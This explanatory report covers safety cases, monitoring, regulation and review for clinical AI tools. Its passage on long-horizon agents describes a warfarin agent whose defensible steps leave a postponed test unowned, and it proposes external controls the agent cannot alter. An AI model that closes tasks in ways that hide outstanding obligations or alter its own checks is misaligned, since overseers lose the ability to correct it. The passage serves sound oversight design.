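A tool can become less safe without any visible fault. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations monitor and govern machine-learning systems in use. They explain that a model's performance can decline while the usual technical measures, such as processor and memory use, stay normal.

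This decline often comes from covariate drift or concept drift. In covariate drift, the inputs change. For example, Fell Valley might start admitting sicker patients, or acne patients might buy phones whose cameras show redness differently. In concept drift, the right answer for the same inputs changes, as when new research favours giving vasopressors earlier. Software can detect covariate drift quickly by comparing current inputs with the test data. That comparison won't detect a change in the best treatment if the patients look the same, so staff have to follow outcomes and new guidelines.

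Each assumption in the safety case needs something to measure, a trigger and a response that staff have agreed in advance. For the sepsis tool at level 1, part of the list might be:

| Assumption | What to track | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure readings reach the tool within a minute | Age of each reading | A reading is older than a minute | The tool withholds advice for that patient |
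| Patients resemble those in the tests | Severity of illness and share with heart failure, each month | Either leaves the range in the test data | The affected group returns to silent running |
| Doctors check the advice | Rejection rate and time before acceptance | Doctors accept advice within seconds on several nights | Night use returns to silent running |
| The definition of unsafe treatment is current | New guidelines, drugs and monitors | Any relevant change | The safety officer re-examines the case |
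| The tool is the version that testers approved | Version number | The numbers differ | The tool stops |

Most of these responses narrow the tool's authority without removing it. A problem with night staffing is no reason to withdraw useful advice during the day, and staff may report problems sooner if the response is proportionate.

Nirujan and colleagues find that existing monitoring systems rarely connect warnings to the people who must act on them. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic use. A hospital should therefore test its own triggers, for instance by feeding old readings into a copy of the system and timing how long someone takes to respond.

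Each update also needs new evidence in the safety case, whether or not regulators require approval for it. Software can automatically block a new version that fails a safety test or lacks a reliable record of its origin.

Old cases can supply some of the evidence for an updated version with little new review. Suppose physicians have found no errors in 500 cases, and the new version gives the same answer in 470 of them. The physicians then have to review only the 30 answers that changed. If they find no errors in those, the new version also has 500 clean cases and the same 0.6% upper bound on its error rate. This works only if the developers did not use those cases to build the update and current patients still resemble the patients in them. A short period of silent running would test the second condition.

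### When acceptable steps add up to harm

Reviewers who check prescriptions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several decisions. This matters more as developers build agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, such as ordering tests, contacting patients and updating records. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a "trajectory safety case" for judging whether an agent that manages a patient over time should still have authority over that patient, given everything that has already happened.

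Their example is a patient who takes warfarin and has had stable results on the INR, a blood test that shows how slowly the blood clots. The patient is travelling when the next test is due. Under a clinician-approved protocol, the agent postpones the test briefly, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in the target range, and closes the task of contacting the patient.

Each step is defensible by itself. But closing the task may delete the only reminder, and perhaps nobody is now responsible for the postponed test. If the patient starts another medicine that strengthens warfarin's effect, the risk of serious bleeding could rise without anyone noticing.

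A physician who reviewed a random 10% of the agent's actions would probably miss this problem, because the chance of seeing all four steps would be one in 10,000. Reviewers of such agents should sample whole patient histories instead.

Liu and Liu want the care team to track how much room for correction remains, which they call the recovery margin. It has three parts:

- biological reserve: whether the patient's condition still allows effective treatment
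- operational reserve: whether staff can reach, test and treat the patient in time
- epistemic reserve: whether there is enough reliable information to recognise the problem and choose a response

They advise against combining these into one score, because strength in one cannot make up for a dangerous lack of another. For example, a good INR result from last month does not help if nobody can reach the patient today. They also distinguish this margin from the ability to undo a single action. Anyone can reopen a closed task, but that helps only if they discover in time that they need to.

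The agent should lose some of its authority while staff still have time to correct the problem. Suppose the clinic's deadline for the postponed test is 14 days away. If staff need one day to notice a problem, three to reach the patient and two to run and review the test, they need six days in total. The agent's authority should therefore narrow on day eight unless someone has confirmed the test.

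Liu and Liu propose enforcing that limit with separate software that the agent cannot alter. The agent could still try to contact the patient, but could not postpone the test again or change the dose. The patient would keep taking warfarin as before. The handover would be complete only once a clinician understood what had happened and accepted responsibility, and only a person could restore the agent's authority.

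The trajectory safety case has four areas of claims:

| Area | What the case has to establish | Warfarin example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation and control | What the agent may do, and when its authority narrows or ends | It may postpone a test once, within the protocol |
| Records and obligations | What the agent has done, what remains to be done and who is responsible | The test stays on the list until a clinician has reviewed the result |
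| Supervision, degradation and rescue | Someone can take over in time, and essential functions continue meanwhile | A backup clinic takes the case if the first does not accept it |
| Continuing evidence | Tests and monitoring still support the case as patients, staff and software change | Staff compare overdue tests with those of patients whom people manage |

Developers would supply evidence about each version of the agent, but the health system would own the safety case because supervision and rescue depend on local staff. Liu and Liu add that the same delay leaves less room for correction where laboratories and urgent care are harder to reach. Narrowing the agent's authority can also harm patients who have no other source of care.

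The sepsis tool could have the same problem with fluid. A tool that gave 200 mL every hour would stay within the 2022 study's limit of 240 mL an hour for overloaded patients, but would give 10 litres in 50 hours. The safety case needs a limit on the running total as well as on each dose.

Liu and Liu acknowledge that their proposal has not been tested in practice, and they leave the thresholds for each disease to later research. They also warn that the system may call clinicians too often, or that clinicians may start approving requests out of habit. If an agent managed 1,000 patients and handed over 5% of them each week, at 20 minutes per handover, clinicians would spend about 17 hours a week on handovers. When staff cannot keep up, Liu and Liu advise giving the agent less to do or adding supervision, rather than switching off the warnings.

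They want researchers to compare the full system with existing safeguards, including a very simple one, before anyone concludes that the system is safer. For the warfarin patient, a daily list of overdue tests that a named nurse checks might work as well as the full system.

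## Who has to accept the case, and what they ask for

A tool can move to the next stage only when someone with the authority to approve it accepts the evidence. In England, a hospital has to receive the manufacturer's safety case and write its own. Medical device regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union ask for much of the same evidence, but seldom for the argument that connects it.

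### England: one case from the manufacturer and one from the hospital

In the UK, assurance comes from medical device regulation, clinical safety standards, evaluation by NICE (which advises the NHS on whether treatments are worth their cost) and the regulation of health professionals, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. Only the clinical safety standards require a safety case.

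DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. The current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England. Under each standard, a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, oversees two main documents. The hazard log lists each hazard with its causes, controls and remaining risk. The clinical safety case report presents the safety case.

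The manufacturer must share its report with the hospital, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* explains. It must also identify any "transferred" controls, which are safeguards that it leaves to the hospital. For the sepsis tool at level 1, the two sets of documents might include:

| | Manufacturer (DCB0129) | Northgate (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case report | The tool is acceptably safe for adults with sepsis if a doctor decides every dose | The tool is acceptably safe in this unit, with these staff and monitors |
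| Hazard log entry | The model recommends no vasopressor when pressure is low; a fixed rule blocks the advice | The tool has no record of fluid given in theatre; staff exclude surgical patients |
| Transferred control | Pressure readings must be less than a minute old | Tests show that readings arrive within a minute |

The site matters under the English standards because every hospital has to assess its own risks. Autonomy matters much less, since neither standard has a scale for it and a team has to decide for itself to state the level in the report.

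Greater autonomy can take a tool outside the scope of the standards. They cover medical software that forms part of a health IT system, such as a drug-interaction checker in a prescribing system, but not standalone medical software or software embedded in a physical device, such as an insulin pump. Both safety cases are compulsory if the sepsis tool advises doctors through the electronic record, but neither is compulsory if a manufacturer builds the same model into an infusion pump that changes doses itself.

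The pump's manufacturer would still have to manage risk as a device maker, usually under the international standard ISO 14971. But the AI and Digital Regulations Service points out that the manufacturer need not show the hospital its risk file and only has to disclose the residual risks in the instructions, manual or labelling. The hospital would then know less about the version that acts by itself than about the one that only advises. The hospital should ask for a full safety case in the purchase contract, whichever version it buys.

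NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but health and care bodies currently only have to "have regard to" them, which means taking them seriously and having a good reason for any departure. Since July 2025 the underlying law has provided for a duty to comply with information standards, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the two standards.

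### What users of the standards want to change

NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, then ran a public consultation on both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The focus groups, which included manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers, all wanted the standards to stay mandatory and found no existing standard that could replace them. Many of the participants work with the standards for a living, so their support is less persuasive than it looks and their criticisms are more credible.

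Every group said the standards lacked important material, including on AI governance and on how complex systems interact. Participants also wanted better guidance on monitoring after a system goes live. NHS England adds that many developers now release software in small, frequent updates instead of designing, building and delivering a system in a single sequence. A safety case report written for one large release is therefore soon out of date.

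Participants consistently found enforcement too weak and wanted better tracking of compliance, clearer consequences for ignoring the standards and closer links with inspections. Buyers routinely check for DCB0129 compliance during NHS procurement, so the hospital may be the first outsider to read the manufacturer's argument. The reports vary in quality, and a hospital with little safety expertise may not notice a weak one.

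Many participants also favoured risk tiers, with stricter requirements for the most dangerous systems. This would help a safety officer who now has to apply the same standard to an appointment system and a dosing tool. But risk tiers alone would not distinguish between levels of autonomy. A system that advises on noradrenaline and one that controls it automatically might both be in the top tier, although they need different evidence.

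### The National Commission's 44 recommendations

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the National Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance commits the government to act, but manufacturers have to meet the existing rules until the government and regulators change them.

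The recommendation closest to staged autonomy is a provisional licence. The press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. Utah's prescribing pilots follow a similar pattern. The press release does not specify the safety standard a model would have to meet, and the scheme's value will depend on that standard. If the only requirement were a period without reported harm, an unsafe tool could easily meet it.

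HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the first deployments could be partnerships with healthcare providers that can demonstrate enough "AI readiness". In March, commissioners had discussed accrediting such providers in tiers, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026). The minutes state that the idea was a prompt for discussion and was not under active development.

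Starting in well-prepared hospitals protects the first patients, but the resulting evidence may not apply to other hospitals. A tool that received full authorisation at hospitals like Northgate would have been tested where doctors arrive within three minutes, so the results would not show that it is safe at Fell Valley at night. The full authorisation should therefore state the conditions in which the tool was tested, and a hospital with weaker monitoring or fewer staff should have to produce its own evidence.

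Like any overall readiness score, accreditation tiers could also hide gaps such as Northgate's missing fluid records. The Commission's other proposal, a readiness toolbox for specific medical products, is more promising because a hospital would use it to assess its own readiness for the tool it wants to deploy. Hospitals would share their risk controls and in return get access to other hospitals' methods, which might save Fell Valley some work in developing its own.

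The Commission heard consistent support for human oversight. Patient Safety Learning reports that respondents to the Commission's call for evidence strongly agreed that AI should not be fully responsible for clinical decisions. In workshops with 78 members of the public, participants treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. These views are a good reason to involve clinicians, but they are not evidence that clinicians catch errors. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge AI initiative ai@cam, warns that oversight becomes superficial when a person is nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already settled.

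The Commission wants the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on human factors (how people actually work with equipment) during design and testing, which could help to produce that evidence. England's safety investigation body welcomed this recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026). If the MHRA used the guidance to ask manufacturers to measure how often clinicians stop unsafe advice, a hospital would at least have a figure to compare with its own.

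For agents that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, the commissioners proposed a path like a doctor's career. Agents would have "to demonstrate capability over time before being exposed to higher risk activities", according to minutes quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. Starting with lower-risk work is sensible, but a model's good record is less reliable evidence than a doctor's. A junior doctor who handles routine cases well has usually learned something useful for harder ones, whereas a model can do well for months and then fail on the first unusual patient. An update may also suddenly replace the model with a different version. A good record should therefore count only for the version and the tasks that produced it.

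Several other recommendations would make a safety case easier to maintain. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists a device regime based on what each function does, and version control that lets people trace which model is in use. A regime based on function suits a product that both monitors patients and recommends doses, because its functions may be at different levels of autonomy. The Commission also wants contracts to state which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital each provide, so that front-line staff are not left responsible for everything after deployment. Northgate could include this in its next contract without waiting for new law.

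### United States: evidence for the device, little for the hospital

In its final guidance on infusion pumps, issued in 2014, the FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a "safety assurance case" with their applications. In it, the manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use in its intended environment.

That guidance covers pumps, not decision-support software in general. The pump that delivers noradrenaline therefore needs an explicit argument, but separate software that recommends the dose does not. If a manufacturer combined the two in a closed-loop pump, the FDA would probably expect an assurance case for the whole product. In England, the same design would take the software outside the standards that require one.

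The FDA first has to decide whether software is a medical device at all. Under US law, some decision-support software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional by making recommendations about care.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations.

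The third condition excludes software that itself treats the patient, and the fourth excludes advice that a professional cannot check. The sepsis tool would fail the fourth even at level 1, because its advice is critical and urgent. The fourth condition is the only place where US rules draw a clear line based on whether a clinician can check the advice. But the FDA applies the test to the product's intended use, so the result is the same whether a hospital has one doctor for five patients or one for 50.

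In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled software that does count as a device. The agency asks manufacturers to describe the intended users, their training, the setting, and how much the device automates compared with current care. It also asks how they collected their data, how the model performs in different patient groups, and how they manage risk. A team could take most of this from the model module and the operating scope. In the draft, the FDA does not ask manufacturers to argue that the amount of evidence is right for the amount of automation, so its reviewers have to judge that without such an argument.

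Manufacturers can also agree some future changes with the FDA in advance through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. A plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for making and controlling them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The National Commission wants the MHRA to provide a similar route, and its members said monitoring in use should be part of such plans.

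These plans suit learned tools, but they can undermine a hospital's argument. Suppose a plan lets the manufacturer retrain the sepsis model every year, as long as the new version makes unsafe choices in fewer than one in 100 low-pressure episodes. The new version may meet that limit but make mistakes that are harder to spot, so doctors catch a smaller share of them. The regulator would have no reason to object, but Northgate's measured catch rate would be out of date. The contract therefore has to give the hospital notice of the change and time to repeat the test.

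US hospitals have no national equivalent of DCB0160. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, have issued guidance on governance, safety reporting and assessing risk and bias. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes this guidance as voluntary. It calls for policies on local validation and monitoring, but a hospital could follow all of it without arguing that a particular tool is safe on a particular ward. According to 24x7, the two organisations also plan a voluntary certification programme.

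### European Union: oversight that must fit the level of autonomy

The EU's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk and requires developers to design it for human oversight. UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) says there are strong arguments for a similar rule in the UK, but that doctors who supervise negligently might then be liable.

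Article 14 of the EU AI Act is closer to this kind of safety case than any British or American rule. It requires human oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

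A team could use its oversight and site modules to meet both articles. But the Act requires that people be able to intervene, and a doctor with an override button and a training certificate may still miss half of the tool's errors. The team should include in the safety case the measured rate at which doctors catch these errors, even if no regulator asks for it.

Level 4 is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires effective oversight for as long as the system is in use. The manufacturer of an eye-screening tool might argue that regular expert review of a sample of cases is enough because the disease progresses slowly. That argument would not work for a system that doses noradrenaline, which changes blood pressure within minutes.

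These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers have to satisfy the existing device regulation, which classifies decision software mainly by how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient. A sepsis dosing tool would probably be in the highest class whether it advised or acted.

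### One safety case for several readers

A manufacturer that sells in all three markets can write one safety case and extract a different set of documents for each reader:

| Part of the safety case | Who uses it | How the demand varies |
|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy and operating scope | FDA and EU reviewers, to understand the intended use | The FDA asks how much the device automates; the English standards have no scale |
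| Hazards and controls | Device regulators, and English hospitals through the hazard log | English hospitals add local hazards |
| Model module | Device regulators, and English hospitals through the manufacturer's report | Mostly with the severity of harm |
| Human oversight module | EU regulators, and the FDA when it decides whether software is exempt | With autonomy and context in the EU; at a single dividing line in the US |
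| Site module | The hospital's own safety officer in England; the deploying organisation in the EU | With the site; voluntary in the US |
| Monitoring and planned changes | Device regulators and hospitals | With risk; the National Commission wants more of it in the UK |
| Argument that connects the parts | English hospitals, and the FDA for infusion pumps | Depends on the type of product, not its autonomy |

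None of these readers explicitly asks for an argument that connects the level of autonomy to the site. A regulator may see the model's error rate, and a hospital may know how many doctors work at night, but nobody has to show that the residual risk is acceptable given both. If the manufacturer's label already allows a hospital to stop checking each dose before the tool gives it, nobody requires a new argument just because the hospital does so.

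None of them asks for a general case covering the clinical pathway either, the middle layer that railway engineers would write.

In England, the hospital's clinical safety case report is the best place for the missing argument, because the safety officer who signs it knows the rotas and can obtain the manufacturer's figures. An American or European hospital would have to write such a report without being asked, and would need a contract requiring the manufacturer to supply those figures.

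## Reviewing a safety case and the ways it goes wrong

Someone in the hospital has to read the finished safety case and decide whether staff may use the tool. The people who wrote it usually want the tool approved. The loss of a British military aircraft shows what can happen when reviewers go along with them.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a bay with no fire-suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

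The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team produced a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. According to the Haddon-Cave inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that later destroyed XV230, and did not tell its customer how many. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

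In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) reports that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He found similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally. They were too long and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and their writers argued that equipment was safe without asking what might make it unsafe. A witness at an earlier rail inquiry had similarly complained that auditors followed paper trails and did not check what staff were actually doing.

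A hospital can easily repeat the "safe anyway" mistake by assuming a tool is safe because doctors have used it for two years without complaint. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, since harmful doses are easy to miss.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to rename them "risk cases", keep them short and write them in-house with front-line staff. He also agreed with two York researchers that authors should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. A reviewer can apply this by reading the list of unresolved hazards before the conclusion.

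### Does arguing for safety create the bias?

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, thinks the safety case method itself is partly to blame when safety cases go wrong. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she criticised using safety cases to certify systems. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among her objections and notes that these objections echo Haddon-Cave's findings.

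Leveson (2014) prefers a required process, arguing that engineers who must follow set steps do not get to choose what the regulator sees. She was writing on a safety engineers' mailing list, in a discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why bias doesn't also affect the people who certify airliners if it is such a big problem.

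A required process would leave the people writing a clinical safety case with fewer choices, but somebody would still have to decide which hazards to test and which patients to include. There is also no settled process for a tool that learned its dosing from old records. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that when engineers only have to satisfy a standard, the safety argument stays implicit, so a regulator may approve a system without noticing that the argument is weak.

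Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is poor evidence against safety cases, because offshore work is dangerous anyway and Britain's oil industry adopted safety cases after a disaster.

Her point about bias is much stronger, and even supporters of safety cases accept it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that engineers write the case only at the end of development, but they call confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias.

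If authors cannot remove their own bias, someone else has to correct for it. The usual remedies are an independent review and a deliberate search for reasons why each claim could be false. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that independence does not help if the reviewer does not read the evidence. A hospital's reviewer should not report to whoever bought the tool, and needs the original test results and enough time to study them. Small hospitals could review each other's safety cases. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe", which is a good starting point.

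### What happened when health care tried it

Two studies have examined real safety cases in the NHS. In the first, *What is the safety case for health IT?* (2018), Habli, White and colleagues held three workshops with 34 clinicians and engineers, then reviewed the safety case reports for 20 national and local IT systems in England. They found that teams managed risk systematically and involved clinicians closely, but that the hazard analysis needed more depth and clarity, and teams needed more support from their organisations. Money was short, and health care changed too quickly for teams to explain their evidence in enough detail.

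A learned tool makes hazard analysis harder, because its errors can depend on training data that nobody at the hospital has seen. A reviewer should therefore expect the hazard analysis to be weak and examine it closely. The researchers also found almost no credible health IT safety cases that the public could read, so a safety officer reviewing a first case may have nothing to compare it with.

The second study covered clinical services rather than software. Liberati and colleagues followed nine NHS hospital sites that took part in an improvement programme between 2011 and 2016. They conducted 143 interviews and analysed 13 safety cases, which ranged from 14 to 360 pages and listed between five and 99 hazards each.

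The teams described hazards much better than they argued for safety. None of the 13 safety cases contained a clear safety claim supported by a strong argument, and none explicitly discussed whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Some teams listed what they had done instead of showing how safe the service had become, and some claimed improvements that statistical analysis did not support.

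Some senior leaders welcomed the safety cases, but others worried that a well-documented risk would draw money away from problems already harming patients. One compared the usual approach to a council waiting for a death before paying for a road crossing.

One team's safety case reported that its service could fail in 99 ways, was less reliable than it should be and needed radical redesign. The case was useful even though it did not show that the service was safe. The hospitals running the service could hardly stop treating patients while they fixed the problems, but a hospital considering a new tool can leave it switched off, so its reviewer has less reason to accept an unfinished argument.

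Neither study shows that safety cases reduce harm. The 2018 study examined how people wrote and used them, and Liberati and colleagues say that poor data limited their ability to measure any effect on safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found that the evidence from other industries was little better. The main investigation of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews with people who use them. The accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

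They add that most safety activities have the same problem, so researchers should compare safety cases with alternatives such as a detailed hazard log. They also suggest that the benefit may depend on how new the technology is. A more rigorous argument might add little for conventional aircraft brakes but prevent incidents with an aircraft that taxis by itself. If that untested idea is right, machine-learned tools are among the systems most likely to benefit. Until someone tests it, a reviewer should give a tool no credit merely for having a safety case.

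### Writing down the doubts

A reviewer who searches for weaknesses needs somewhere to record them. A reason why a claim may be false is called a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, while an undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence does not support it. A reviewer may also find a gap, where nobody has collected the evidence at all. For the claim that the sepsis tool makes an unsafe choice in at most one in 100 low-pressure episodes, the record might read:

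| Doubt | Type | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| In the silent trial, the tool withheld treatment in four of 150 low-pressure episodes | Rebutting defeater | A fixed rule that blocks the unsafe choice, and a new test |
| Every test patient had continuous pressure readings, but this ward takes one every 15 minutes | Undercutting defeater | A repeat of the test with readings 15 minutes apart |
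| Nobody has reported results for patients with heart failure | Gap | Results for that group, or a rule that keeps them off the tool |

GSN has an extension for drawing such challenges beside the challenged claims. The GSN standard also describes a four-step review, and *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises it. The reviewer first identifies the claims and the evidence for each, then looks for structural errors such as circular arguments, then checks that the wording is complete and clear. In the last step, the reviewer asks whether the argument is convincing and tries to defeat it. This step takes the most clinical knowledge, and a reviewer who has spent days piecing together a badly organised document may never reach it. A hospital should send such a document back.

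Each doubt then needs an outcome. The authors can answer it with evidence, or a named person can accept the remaining risk and explain why. Otherwise the doubt stays open and limits how staff may use the tool. A promise of future work is not an answer, and ONR warns about authors who move unsolved problems into an action plan with no firm dates. It also describes cases where an assumption on an early page, such as "the two safety systems are far enough apart", is treated as fact on later pages. A reviewer can catch this by listing every assumption at the start and looking for the evidence behind each.

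### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Some researchers want reviewers to calculate how confident they should be in a whole argument. Typically, experts judge how likely each claim is to be true, and a formula or a network of probabilities combines their answers. The result depends on those judgments, whereas the 95% confidence in a test result comes from counting cases.

Suppose a safety case rests on three claims, all of which must be true, and the reviewer is 90% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be 73% sure of the top claim (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But if one mistake, such as a faulty pressure sensor, would make all three claims false, the figure could be as high as 90%. If no two of the claims can be false together, it is 70%. With ten such claims, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 90%.

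A worse problem is that deleting one of the three claims, such as the one about monitoring, raises the score from 73% to 81%, even though the hospital then has less reason to trust the tool. The formula also leaves out hazards that nobody thought of.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of the proposed techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually work through one example that gives a plausible answer, and seldom run a controlled experiment or check the method against past cases.

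Supporters of numerical confidence estimates can fairly reply that numbers reveal disagreements that phrases such as "high confidence" hide. If one reviewer is 95% sure that doctors will notice an error and another is 60% sure, they should find out why they differ before either of them signs. But setting a pass mark for the whole case is a poor use of these numbers, because authors can reach it by leaving out the claims they find hardest to prove.

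### Language models as reviewers

In late 2025, Yu and colleagues reported a test of whether language models could do some of the reviewing. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four published cases, including one for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. Each model reviewed every case using each of the four GSN review steps and three kinds of instruction, with five repeats of each combination, for a total of 960 reviews.

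The models found some real faults. DeepSeek-R1, for example, flagged an unsupported claim that the pump's designers had addressed the risk of overdose. Reviews were more specific when the models were instructed to identify each problem, explain it and suggest a fix.

But the models referred to parts of a case that did not exist, and missed duplicate labels after the researchers had told them to list every one. They also disagreed about quality. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The models' average scores looked similar, so a hospital that compared only averages would have missed the disagreement.

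The study cannot show what share of faults the models found, because nobody had a complete list of the faults in the four cases. One researcher judged all 960 reviews. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to check and refine the models' reviews. Newer models have replaced the four models tested and may do much better, but a hospital can find out only by planting known faults in a safety case and counting how many a model detects.

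Even a model that found every fault in the text of a safety case could not establish whether the case's claims were true. It can detect that the case gives no response times for the night shift, but somebody has to visit the ward at night to measure them.

### A short safety case with five faults

In this invented example, Fell Valley, the small hospital with six intensive-care beds, wants to use the sepsis tool day and night. Every patient on the tool now has an arterial line for continuous pressure readings. The hospital's safety case is short:

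| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The tool is acceptably safe for adults with sepsis in this unit | The five claims below |
| It operates at level 1 | Doctors remain responsible for every dose. The pump adopts the tool's dose after ten minutes unless a doctor cancels it |
| It does not leave low blood pressure untreated | In 10,000 past decisions, 98% of its doses were acceptable |
| Doctors will catch any remaining errors | All of them have completed the manufacturer's training |
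| Staff correct low blood pressure within 20 minutes | In drills at Northgate, the longest delay was 11 minutes |
| The hospital will respond if the tool becomes less safe | A committee reviews its performance every three months and takes appropriate action |

The reviewer should begin with the level of autonomy, because it determines what else the safety case must prove. The safety case puts the tool at level 1 because doctors are responsible for every dose, but the level depends on what happens before a dose takes effect, and here the dose changes even if no doctor has looked at it. One doctor covers six patients and cannot watch them all continuously, so the tool is at level 3 at best. At night, when the doctor also covers another ward, the delay can reach 23 minutes, which is over the limit. Nobody can then be sure of stepping in before a patient is harmed, so the tool is effectively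 at level 4.

The simplest fix is to change the software so that no dose reaches the pump until a doctor approves it. The tool would then be at level 1, as long as doctors have time to check each dose. If the hospital wants to keep the automatic changes, it has to write a safety case for the higher level.

The 98% average over all 10,000 decisions cannot rule out frequent failures when blood pressure is low. The tool made 200 unacceptable choices, an unreported number of them at low pressure. If 300 decisions involved low pressure and all 200 unacceptable choices were among them, the tool failed in two-thirds of the cases that this claim is about. To repair the claim, the manufacturer has to report the low-pressure episodes separately for each patient group, with enough independent episodes to support the stated limit. The team should also add a fixed rule that blocks the unsafe choice.

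The evidence about doctors does not include how many unsafe doses they catch. Training certificates show only that they attended a course. ONR lists the same fault in nuclear safety cases, where authors assume that operators will act correctly and in time but offer little or no proof. Setting the catch rate to zero quickly shows how much depends on this assumption, because the tool must then meet the limit on untreated episodes by itself. To repair the claim, the hospital has to measure how many unsafe doses its own doctors catch, and probably pool the results with similar hospitals.

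The reviewer can find the borrowed evidence by checking where and when each test took place and which version of the tool it used. The 11-minute figure came from Northgate, where a doctor can reach the patient in three minutes at any hour. Fell Valley might do equally well by day, but the Northgate drills don't prove it, and Fell Valley's own figures show that the claim is false at night. Fell Valley should run its own drills on both shifts and keep the tool off at night until staff can meet the limit.

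To test the monitoring claim, the reviewer can ask the safety officer which result next month would make the hospital switch the tool off. If the officer cannot name one, "appropriate action" could mean anything. Three months is also far too long to wait, and even then Fell Valley will have treated too few patients for harm to show in its death rate. The hospital needs triggers that staff can recognise at once. For example, if low pressure goes untreated for more than 20 minutes after the tool gave unsafe advice, the tool should return to silent running until someone has investigated. The safety case should also include the automatic checks for old pressure readings and unapproved versions.

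The consultant named as safety officer has no time for the work. The hospital must give the consultant that time, appoint a deputy, and let either of them stop the tool without waiting for the committee.

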